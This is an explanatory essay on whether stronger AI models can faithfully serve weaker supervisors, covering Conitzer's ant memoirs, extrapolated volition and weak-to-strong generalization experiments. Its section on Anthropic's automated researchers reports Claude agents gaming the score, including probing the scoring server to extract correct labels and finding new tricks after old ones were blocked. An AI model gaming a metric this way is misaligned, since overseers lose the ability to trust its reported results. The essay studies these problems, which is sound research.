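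Similarity scores can be misleading, however. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters by measuring how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. A substantial part of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. Some earlier results also count against strong versions of the hypothesis. In a 2023 study that Erik and colleagues cite, networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

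Nearly all large language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may agree with each other partly because they have all learned how people describe the world. Shared concepts are enough for many present uses, since the reviewer needs the model to share her concepts, whatever the reason. The agreement is much less reassuring for a system that gets most of its concepts from its own discoveries, like the one Soares imagines.

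### Having a concept is different from acting on it

A model may share the reviewer's concept of privacy but not act on it, because training may have tied its choices to its concept of what she would approve. Similarly, most methods in the experiment by Canavan and colleagues picked out political leaning instead of accuracy.

*Convergence Without Understanding* found a similar division between how models represent a problem and how they act on it. The models were similar mainly in the stages that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and they were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It concludes that models come to share a way of perceiving inputs, but not the computations that turn those perceptions into actions. Two models could therefore represent the request about left-handed accountants in much the same way, yet one might refuse it while the other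 answered.

Developers might try to make the connection themselves by finding the concept inside the model and strengthening its influence. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested how far this can be done without affecting other concepts. It used several methods to find features, which are patterns of activity inside a model. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even under idealised conditions, although each feature typically responded to only one. Each concept was also spread over many features. A company that strengthened its model's concern for privacy in this way might also make the model less willing to tell the reviewer what it had done.

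## What would count as faithful when the weak agent cannot understand the options?

The reviewer would see what was wrong with the accountant's average as soon as somebody pointed it out, and she could improve her rule. But a much more capable model might find options that nobody could explain to her. She couldn't improve her rule to cover those options, and it isn't obvious what following her intent would mean for them.

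People can't give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, so *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (Conitzer, 2025) uses an analogy. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. The humans count as aligned if they do what the ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it. A biologist who cared for ants according to her own idea of what is good for them wouldn't count. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment works as designed and asks whether it would be worth having.

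### Seven ways to serve ants

In the first memoir, the humans have fixed tasks, building bridges for their colony and spearing anteaters. They never study the world, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do. This doesn't especially trouble them, because they are still doing their tasks well.

The humans in the second memoir have a satisfaction signal, which is a deep pleasure in killing anteaters, and may pursue it however they like. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them next to the colonies and spear them, sometimes after an anteater has eaten a lot of ants. If the ants understood this, they would rather have no humans at all, but nobody can explain the farms to them, even afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which people can at least foresee.

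One way to prevent anteater farms is to restrict what the humans may do. The next three memoirs try different restrictions while a fungus spreads through the colonies:

- **Familiar actions only.** The humans may study anything but may act only as they always have, like a model trained on demonstrations. They identify the fungus and go on building bridges.
- **Advice only.** The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants die anyway because the warning doesn't help them escape. They can't explain infectious disease. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.
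- **Recognisable interventions only.** The humans may act on their own theories if the ants could recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies eventually collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They fill Mars with laboratories, use other planets for the ants' defence and start to intervene against volcanoes and meteorites. The ants are extremely well protected, but they can never settle another planet, because that would require a slightly different ant hill. Conitzer also questions devoting a whole universe to one species on one planet, and doubts whether anyone could separate the protected concepts neatly from everything else.

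The last memoir tests the idea of doing what the ants would want if they understood their options. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be relying on its own view of what is good for them.

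The fungus case is less hopeless than it appears in the memoirs. An ant can't understand an antifungal, but it can respond to whether its colony is thriving. The humans could follow a rule that allows any means to a result the ants would recognise as good, which would permit the antifungal. This rule isn't tried by itself in any of the memoirs, and Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every possibility. Most patients accept a general anaesthetic on much the same basis, knowing that it will keep them from feeling the operation but not how it works.

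However, the antifungal might also make the colony's queens infertile ten years later. The ants would see a healthy colony now and a dying one later, and would have no way to connect the two. As with the accountant's salary, the result fits an approved category whose description leaves out what matters.

### What would she want if she knew more?

The Council's task is a version of an older proposal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A, so giving him what he asked for doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

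Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want a superintelligent AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and they might change him so much that today's Fred wouldn't recognise him. But some of his present wishes still apply. He wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either of those is.

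Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He describes three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. The ants' spaceships are at a very long distance.

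Philosophers had developed a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that getting what you want can fail to benefit you. For example, a woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Full-information accounts therefore say that a person's good depends on what she would want if fully informed. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton have endorsed or developed such accounts.

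But *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how much a fully informed self needs: information about every life open to her, the ability to understand it, and experience of what each life is like. Once she has all this, she may have little in common with the original person. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, that self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

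Railton tries to avoid this by treating the informed self as an adviser and considering what she would want her actual self to want, given her actual self's circumstances. In the payroll case, the model would try to work out what a version of the reviewer who knew everything about a report would advise her to decide.

### Can the informed self speak for the original?

The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that the adviser may still be too different from the person being advised. According to Norlin's 1995 review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to feel their discomfort. Her informed self needs that empathy to understand the situation fully, and may then want her to be kinder.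 But the actual woman may not care what this more sensitive person wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because a version of her who loved chocolate would.

Railton's adviser also has to adjust her own desires to suit someone else, and Shemmer points out that Railton doesn't explain how. Railton can't just require her to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting that person's good, which is what his account is supposed to define.

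Another objection is that no adviser could combine all the perspectives she needs. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To rank the lives a person could lead, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and he doubts that one consciousness could hold all that knowledge. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument as a choice between two kinds of adviser. One lives each life in turn and remembers them all, but knows too much to experience the later ones as the original person would. The other forgets each life before starting the next, so her verdicts may contradict one another.

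Rosati makes a similar point about character. A choice between peach and licorice ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves your tastes as they were. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of what Norlin calls "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Appreciating either life takes a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

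This would matter in practice if the reviewer's conclusions depended on the order in which she learned things. She might become strict about privacy if she spoke to the accountant first, but more relaxed if she started with the finance director. A model could simulate both conversations and still be unable to determine which version of the reviewer to obey.

### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

The most promising replies require less than full information. Norlin argues that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts in which a person knows everything about her options, so an account based on what she is capable of knowing might escape them. He adds that Rosati finds serious difficulties with the perfect adviser but doesn't show that one is impossible. Gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument assumes a judge who must never make a mistake, a standard no moral system could meet. If the judge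 may sometimes be wrong, partial information and rough comparisons become acceptable.

Sobel has since softened his view. Bramble, reviewing Sobel's book *From Valuing to Value*, says Sobel now thinks it might be enough to compare possible futures two at a time, without comparing every option with every other. Alternatively, each life might get its own score, such as 74 per cent, for how far it satisfies the preferences of the person living it. Bramble doubts both suggestions, asking how someone's preferences about her life could be well enough informed if she knows little about the lives she might have had instead.

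Rosati's worry about authority also has a partial answer. Shemmer reports that Rosati accepts that an informed self could have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person want a better view. Beaulieu (1997), in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, argues that people's ideals about who they want to be are already part of what motivates them. The woman who criticises her friends might wish she were more sensitive, in which case her kinder adviser would reflect an ideal she already has. Yudkowsky includes "the people we wished we were" in his definition for much the same reason.

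These replies work well for short extrapolations. The reviewer needs only one fact, the size of the group, to see why the accountant's average is unacceptable, and learning it wouldn't change her character. The replies don't help the ants much. An account limited to what an ant is capable of knowing leaves out the fungus and everything else the humans have discovered, but if the account uses full information, the adviser is no longer an ant.

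### Deferring, asking and keeping options open

A model could instead preserve the procedure of leaving decisions to its supervisor. If it invents a formula that predicts salaries, it can tell the reviewer that her rules don't cover this kind of report and wait for an answer. It doesn't need a theory of what a better-informed reviewer would say, and she gets a chance to correct any misunderstanding. A corrigible model would also behave this way.

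Yudkowsky combines this approach with extrapolation. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it leaves the options open.

He also wants it to be much easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent an action than to cause one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage everyone to fill their lives with them. In the same document he began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the AI's initial design, because too much built-in caution could make a flawed design hard to replace.

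Deferring to a supervisor that can't answer does harm if the problem gets worse in the meantime. If the humans wait for ants to decide about an antifungal, the fungus will destroy the colonies. Doing nothing therefore also closes options, and the humans have to decide which loss is worse.

"Keep options open" also requires someone to decide which options matter. An ant doesn't know that it could live on another planet. Humans who preserve that possibility for its sake are already guessing what a better-informed ant would want. If they preserve only the options that ants recognise, they may destroy others without noticing any conflict with their instructions. Deference therefore reduces how much a model has to extrapolate, but doesn't remove the need. It works best when mistakes are reversible. For example, the humans could try the antifungal on one colony and wait several generations before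 treating the rest.

### Can anyone consent to what they don't understand?

Asking the weak agent is useful only if it understands the options. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person shouldn't act on an extrapolation of a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. But Yudkowsky applies a different standard to a genie. Suppose a genie tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily tells it to be quiet and obey, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral distinction between this and killing Fred with a bullet. The order doesn't excuse the genie, because it knew what Fred would get and Fred didn't.

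Shemmer sets a condition for when the person can't follow the explanation herself. Her informed self must be able to justify its advice, at least in principle, to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he writes, the advice "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". Someone about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, could in principle see evidence of the mistake. A harder case is someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and whose informed self recommends vanilla because it tasted wonderful. Shemmer argues that the taste can't justify the advice unless vanilla also serves some goal the person already has or should have. Most people would find this too strict, and he accepts that it clashes with ordinary ideas about well-being. He concludes that we must give up either those ideas or the desire-based theory.

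People do what his condition describes all the time. The reviewer can't judge an encryption routine, but she can ask a cryptographer, and her approval is then based on the cryptographer's understanding. Ants have no such expert to ask, and people wouldn't either if no human expert could understand a model's options.

People could still consent to a general policy. For example, they might let the model use any treatment that keeps patients alive, as long as it stops whenever they tell it to. Their consent would be real, because they would understand the aim and could judge the policy by its results so far. But they would be consenting to a risk, and their consent wouldn't show that they would accept each option the model chose, especially if an option had side effects that didn't appear in the results they checked.

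Refusing an option takes less understanding than accepting it. Someone who refuses a treatment that can't be explained to her may lose a great benefit, but nobody does anything to her that she hasn't accepted. This supports Yudkowsky's asymmetry between preventing and causing. The model still has to word the question fairly, because it could get a "yes" to almost anything by mentioning only the parts people like.

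### Would people really be like ants?

The analogy assumes that one side can never understand the other. An ant could never learn about infection, but people once knew nothing about germs and now teach children about them. People have language, writing and a science that each generation extends, so many options that seem incomprehensible today might only need a long explanation.

Conitzer finds it plausible that human understanding can keep growing, perhaps with help from AI, but says this would be enough only if nothing important lies permanently beyond us. He mentions quantum physics as evidence of a limit, because people still have little intuitive understanding of it after a century. However, physicists can predict what quantum systems will do, and engineers use those predictions to build lasers. Someone deciding whether to use a laser needs to know what it will do to her eyes, and she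 can learn that without an intuition for quantum physics. People could therefore make meaningful decisions about many things they don't understand deeply.

A supervisor's time may limit her more than her ability to understand. The mathematicians who examined OpenAI's October manuscripts thought that understanding them all could take months or years. If a model made a thousand decisions a day and each took a month to understand, a reviewer would understand almost none of them, even though she could have understood any one.

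Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while Conitzer's humans can only observe the ants' behaviour and communicate with them in limited ways. A model therefore starts with human concepts and centuries of argument about what people would want in unusual situations. This makes short extrapolations much more reliable, but it helps less with the options Conitzer is concerned with, which no writer ever imagined.

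Conitzer doesn't claim that his argument covers every dangerous AI. He suspects that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind, and describes five possibilities:

| Kind of AI | Why people could still guide it, or why it is a different problem |
|---|---|
| Only slightly beyond human intelligence | With effort and help, people could understand its decisions |
| Vastly superior in some abilities only | It might still cause a catastrophe, for example by quickly releasing a deadly organism, but its general understanding could be inferior to ours |
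| A shallow but excellent imitator of people | The danger comes from its speed, its scale or its effect on society |
| Able to build a more powerful AI | The first task is to stop it from doing so irresponsibly |
| Superior in intellect but without human experience | People would know something it doesn't, namely what being human is like |

Conitzer finds the first possibility hard to believe and the second more realistic. The models of late 2026 are probably closest to the second. They are far ahead of most supervisors in mathematics, but experts can still check much of their work. For such systems, advice or recognisable interventions may be sensible standards. Conitzer also allows that people might settle for some of the memoirs' outcomes even with a superintelligence, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

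### Why moral realism changes the stakes

If nobody can say what the ants would want, the humans might try to do what is right. Whether this makes sense depends on moral realism, which Conitzer describes as the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If the view is true, a superintelligent AI is more likely than people to discover those facts. It might act on them by itself, or alignment might push it far enough in the right direction for it to work out the rest. People could then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If the view is false, the AI has no moral truth to guide it in cases its instructions don't cover, and Conitzer expects unintended consequences to be harder to avoid.

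A similar issue affects extrapolated preferences. Sobel discusses an argument by the philosopher David Enoch, who compares idealising someone's desires to changing the battery in a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we would lose this reason to change the battery. Enoch argues that idealising someone's desires likewise makes sense only if they are supposed to track a good that doesn't depend on them.

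Sobel replies that information helps a person respond to the option as it is. An ice-cream taster cleanses her palate so that she judges the flavour and not the toothpaste, and this makes sense even if no flavour is objectively the best. His reply works for options that a person could experience and still be herself, but it doesn't tell the Council how to idealise an ant. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several possible procedures, from giving someone all the relevant information to staging a negotiation between different perspectives. If two of these procedures gave different answers about the spaceships, and there were no independent fact about what is good for the ants, there might be nothing to make one answer correct.

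Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He takes the idea from computer science, where researchers usually stop looking for a fast, exact method once they know a problem is NP-complete. They still find solutions that are good enough to use, and he thinks people might do the same for alignment, with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection.

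Even if moral realism is true, an AI that does what is right may not do what its supervisors want. Conitzer asks whether people would accept an AI's conclusion that the right thing was to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If the conclusion were correct and the AI acted on it after people refused, it would be acting morally, but it would not be faithful to them.

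## What have experiments with weak supervisors and strong models found?

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model that surpasses them at everything. In 2023 Collin Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI studied a similar situation by having a small language model supervise a larger one. The small model often gets hard questions wrong, but the researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how many of its mistakes the larger model learns.

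### How the experiment works

For each task, the researchers train three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** They train a small model on correct labels for half of the examples. It then labels the other half, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. **The strong model.** They train a larger model on the small model's labels, without telling it which ones are wrong.
3. **The ceiling.** They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out roughly how well it can do the task when its supervisor makes no mistakes.

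Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the strong model closes:

PGR = (strong model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly, the strong model 72 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent. The PGR is then (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4, or 40 per cent. A strong model that copied every one of the supervisor's answers would also get 60 per cent, so its PGR would be 0. To reach 72 per cent, the strong model has to correct at least 12 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes in every 100 questions. The PGR is negative if the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

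The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on human preferences

The first group of tasks were 22 standard sets of language questions, which the researchers converted to a yes-or-no format. Strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors. Even with the widest gaps between the two, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the difference in performance, and the largest models often recovered more than half. The PGR rose with the size of the strong model, which is encouraging because AI models are improving faster than the humans who supervise them.

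Four of the 22 sets asked ethical questions, such as whether somebody's excuse is valid. OpenAI labeled the sets only by number in its charts, for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how the models did on the ethical ones.

The second task was to find the best first move in a chess puzzle. The PGR was above 40 per cent for some pairs in which the two models were similar in size, but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For each supervisor, it fell as the strong model got larger. Some strong models with very weak supervisors played worse than they did with no training on puzzles, so weak supervision can suppress an ability that a model already has.

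The third task is the closest to learning values. The models had to predict which of an AI assistant's responses people preferred, as reward models do, using data from OpenAI's own work on ChatGPT. The strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. The 2023 report concluded that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". The version that OpenAI published at a machine-learning conference in 2024 softened this to "may scale poorly".

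One possible reason is that models fresh from pretraining don't represent this kind of preference very prominently. The researchers continued the strong model's pretraining on the ChatGPT conversations, both good and bad, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The PGR reached 30 to 40 per cent when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking the correct labels.

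### Strong models copy some of the mistakes

On all three tasks, strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the strong model agrees with it on 75, the model repeats at least 15 of the supervisor's mistakes.

When the gap between the models was large, the strong model often improved early in training, then got worse as it started to fit the supervisor's errors. This happened before it had gone through all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. The software company couldn't find this moment for its payroll model, because it has only the reviewer's verdicts to compare the model with.

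Larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller models did. This is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to learn the patterns in those mistakes, and the training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI suggests that the errors of other, smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with fairly little data. If human errors were equally hard to fit, a more capable model might follow the intended rule more closely than a weaker one.

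### Encouraging the strong model to disagree

Since ordinary training rewards a model for matching its supervisor, OpenAI added a term called the auxiliary confidence loss, which also rewards it for sticking to its own opinion. In effect, this changes the label that the model trains on:

new label = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · strong model's own verdict

The strong model's prediction is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its weight, α, rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest models. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30 per cent chance of being correct, but the strong model predicts that it is correct. With α at 0.75, the new label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the model towards "yes", where the original label would have pushed it towards "no".

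With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were closer in size. It also relied on knowing what share of the answers should be "yes". The researchers had balanced the tasks so that half the correct answers were "yes", and they counted as "yes" the half that the strong model rated most likely to be so.

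The method works well if the model's confident answers match what the supervisor meant. But it reinforces any answer the model is confident in, including those based on a proxy, as when it judges political statements by their leaning instead of their accuracy. When a stronger model disagrees with its supervisor on a science question, the model is probably right. But if the payroll model disagrees with the reviewer about who may see salaries, the model's greater ability is a much weaker reason to side with it.

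Another approach is bootstrapping, in which a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. OpenAI tried this in chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been a particular problem, by putting two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. This improved the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest models. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with human preferences, probably because a wide gap hadn't lowered PGR on those tasks.

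Bootstrapping could also pass a systematic error along the chain. If the first model learns the reviewer's blind spot about the date function, it will pass that blind spot on to the next model. It may do so more consistently than the reviewer would, because it doesn't make accidental errors from fatigue or misclicks.

### Are the experiments too easy?

OpenAI points out two important differences between its experiments and the problem they represent, and both could make the results look too good.

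Future models may differ from the ones in these experiments because they will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. That may make it much easier for them to imitate people than it was for these models to imitate a smaller model. OpenAI tested how much this matters by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. The strong model was far more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly any more accurate when they followed a pattern it could easily represent.

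The researchers then made copying as easy as possible by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it was only 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original questions. The strong models knew as much as before, but they almost always learned to copy the supervisor when copying was this easy.

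This is an extreme case, since a real reviewer doesn't write her verdict next to the code. But a model that can predict her verdict from the code alone is in a similar position. The good results on the language tasks may therefore depend partly on a difficulty with imitation that more capable models won't have.

The other difference is that the strong models' pretraining data probably contained many of the answers. For example, it almost certainly included simple science questions like those in the tests. A future model may have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, and these could be harder to bring out. A theoretical study, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), found in simulations that the strong model beat its supervisor only if pretraining had prepared it well enough for the task.

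OpenAI also tried a task where the strong models had never seen any labels. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, supervised two newer networks that had learned only from unlabelled pictures:

| Strong model | AlexNet's accuracy | Strong model's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

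The improvement over the supervisor thus doesn't depend on having seen the answers before, although recognizing ordinary objects is far from a test of superhuman knowledge. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. In the table, the second network was more accurate than the first but had a lower PGR, because it had more ability left to recover.

The main experiments also gave the strong model labels for both easy and hard questions, whereas the reviewer judges only short patches. In a separate test, OpenAI trained models on easy chess puzzles with entirely correct labels. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models generalised better from easy questions to hard ones on the language tasks, where training on easy questions often gave good results overall. Gains can also be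 small when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), ordinary training on weak labels recovered between about 3 and 30 per cent of the gap.

### A pilot study on safety

Most of OpenAI's tasks had little to do with safety. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tried tasks closer to safety in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

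In the safety task, the small version of GPT-2 supervised the medium version in recognising unsafe requests. The supervisor scored 0.725, the strong model 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. The researchers also trained several weak supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. This raised the strong model's score slightly, to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisor had also improved.

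The toxicity task scored text the models wrote, and lower scores were better. The weak supervisor's continuations averaged 0.259, the strong model's 0.222, and the ceiling model's 0.200. By the study's own formula, this is a PGR of about 0.63. The study instead reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

The legal task only required the models to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The strong model again did better than its supervisor.

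Weak supervision can reduce toxic writing as well as improve answers to yes-or-no questions. But the models in this study were tiny and years out of date even in 2024, and the researchers didn't report how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. In one example, both the weak supervisor and the strong model failed to recognise an unsafe request and answered it. Recognising unsafe requests is also a classification task, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model would refuse them.

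### Claude agents search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents could do some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise the PGR. They could run their own experiments, share findings on a forum and send their predictions to a server that returned a score. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

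The agents worked mainly on chat preferences, the same kind of task on which OpenAI's models had recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, having worked for 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that the poor results on human preferences in 2023 weren't a fixed limit. However, the models and data were different from OpenAI's, and the agents worked far more hours than the people did. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the test set had in effect become part of the development process.

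New tasks are therefore a better test of these methods. The researchers applied the agents' best method to checking mathematics and code, and it had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

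One of the agents' other methods tries to work out where the supervisor goes wrong. It starts by asking the untrained strong model to compare each pair of responses several times, with different wording and in both orders. It then estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of comparison, such as those where it is unsure or where the strong model disagrees, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two opinions. For example, suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that response A is better. The supervisor prefers B, and on comparisons like this it is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that A is better is then

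(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The strong model trains on these combined probabilities instead of the supervisor's original labels. The method then uses the improved model to repeat the estimates. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any such method needs an assumption about what the supervisor wants. This one assumes that the strong model's initial predictions are a reasonable guide. When those predictions are good, they can correct many of the supervisor's errors, but the method may treat the supervisor's correct labels as errors if the model starts with a mistaken standard for good responses.

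The researchers also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The score improved by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's initial judgments, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they didn't elicit those judgments well enough, because they only let the model make a one-word choice between two responses. Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a trial of the method that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

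### The agents gamed the score

In this experiment, the agents were also strong models working for weaker supervisors, and the PGR was the proxy that the researchers used to judge them. Several agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer.
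- In the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked, without needing either model's judgement.
- Some tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever happened to score best.
- Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring server, by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But according to Wen and colleagues, none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

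The agents' reasons are less clear than their behaviour. An agent that runs a program to see whether it works may think this is a sensible check, but it has missed the purpose of the experiment, which was to learn how to supervise a model when no such check exists. The researchers could recognise this because they still understood the agents' methods, and they say that checking the ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect some future ideas to be much harder to verify. Anthropic has since extended the approach to other alignment problems. In a follow-up study in August 2026, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of faults such as deception and sycophancy.

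### What can a high PGR show about values?

A high PGR is good evidence that the strong model already had most of a skill and that imperfect labels were enough to bring it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which weak labels draw out a feature that the strong model already has.

This could help with values indirectly. OpenAI hoped to bring out skills such as recognising false statements, security flaws and failures to follow instructions, then use the resulting model to judge other systems. The software company could have such a model check the payroll system for the reviewer. She would not need to understand all the code herself, as long as the model had learned what she meant by a fault and not just which faults she tends to notice.

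But the PGR depends on which labels count as correct. In chess, the correct label is the best move, while in the ChatGPT task it is the response a person preferred, even if flattery or a confident mistake swayed them. A PGR of 1 on this task would mean that the strong model had stopped copying the small model's errors and could predict people's preferences as well as if it had trained on them directly. It would then also reproduce those people's errors, and the PGR wouldn't show this because the ceiling model reproduces them too.

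The PGR is also an average and doesn't show which mistakes remain. Suppose the supervisor judges 900 of 1,000 patches correctly, the strong model 970 and the ceiling model 980. The PGR is 70/80, or about 0.88. The strong model's 30 mistakes might involve various minor faults, or all 30 might be approvals of the unchecked date function. In the second case, a model trained to write code that the strong model approves could put the same fault into every program that uses dates.

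OpenAI didn't test this reinforcement learning stage. It listed as an open question whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable when another model is trained to get high scores from it, which is when rare, large errors do the most harm.

The plan behind the experiments also assumes answers to some hard questions about values, and OpenAI says these assumptions still need testing. OpenAI assumes that pretrained models won't have long-term goals of their own, and that a concept such as honesty will extend to new situations in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. It also assumes that developers can make an AI safe enough to do alignment research before anyone settles what human values are.

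In nearly all the tasks in these experiments, the model has to recognise a good answer. A model trained on weak labels could learn to spot misleading summaries perfectly and still write them itself.

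## When does the strong model correct its supervisor, and when does a change of distribution undo this?

In OpenAI's experiments, training rewarded the strong models for matching their supervisors' labels, including the mistakes, yet most of the models ended up more accurate than those labels. Several groups have since tried to prove when this must happen. Their answers depend on how the supervisor's errors relate to what the strong model can represent, and most of the proofs assume that the model will face the same kind of cases it was trained on.

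### Correcting wrong labels and filling in missing ones

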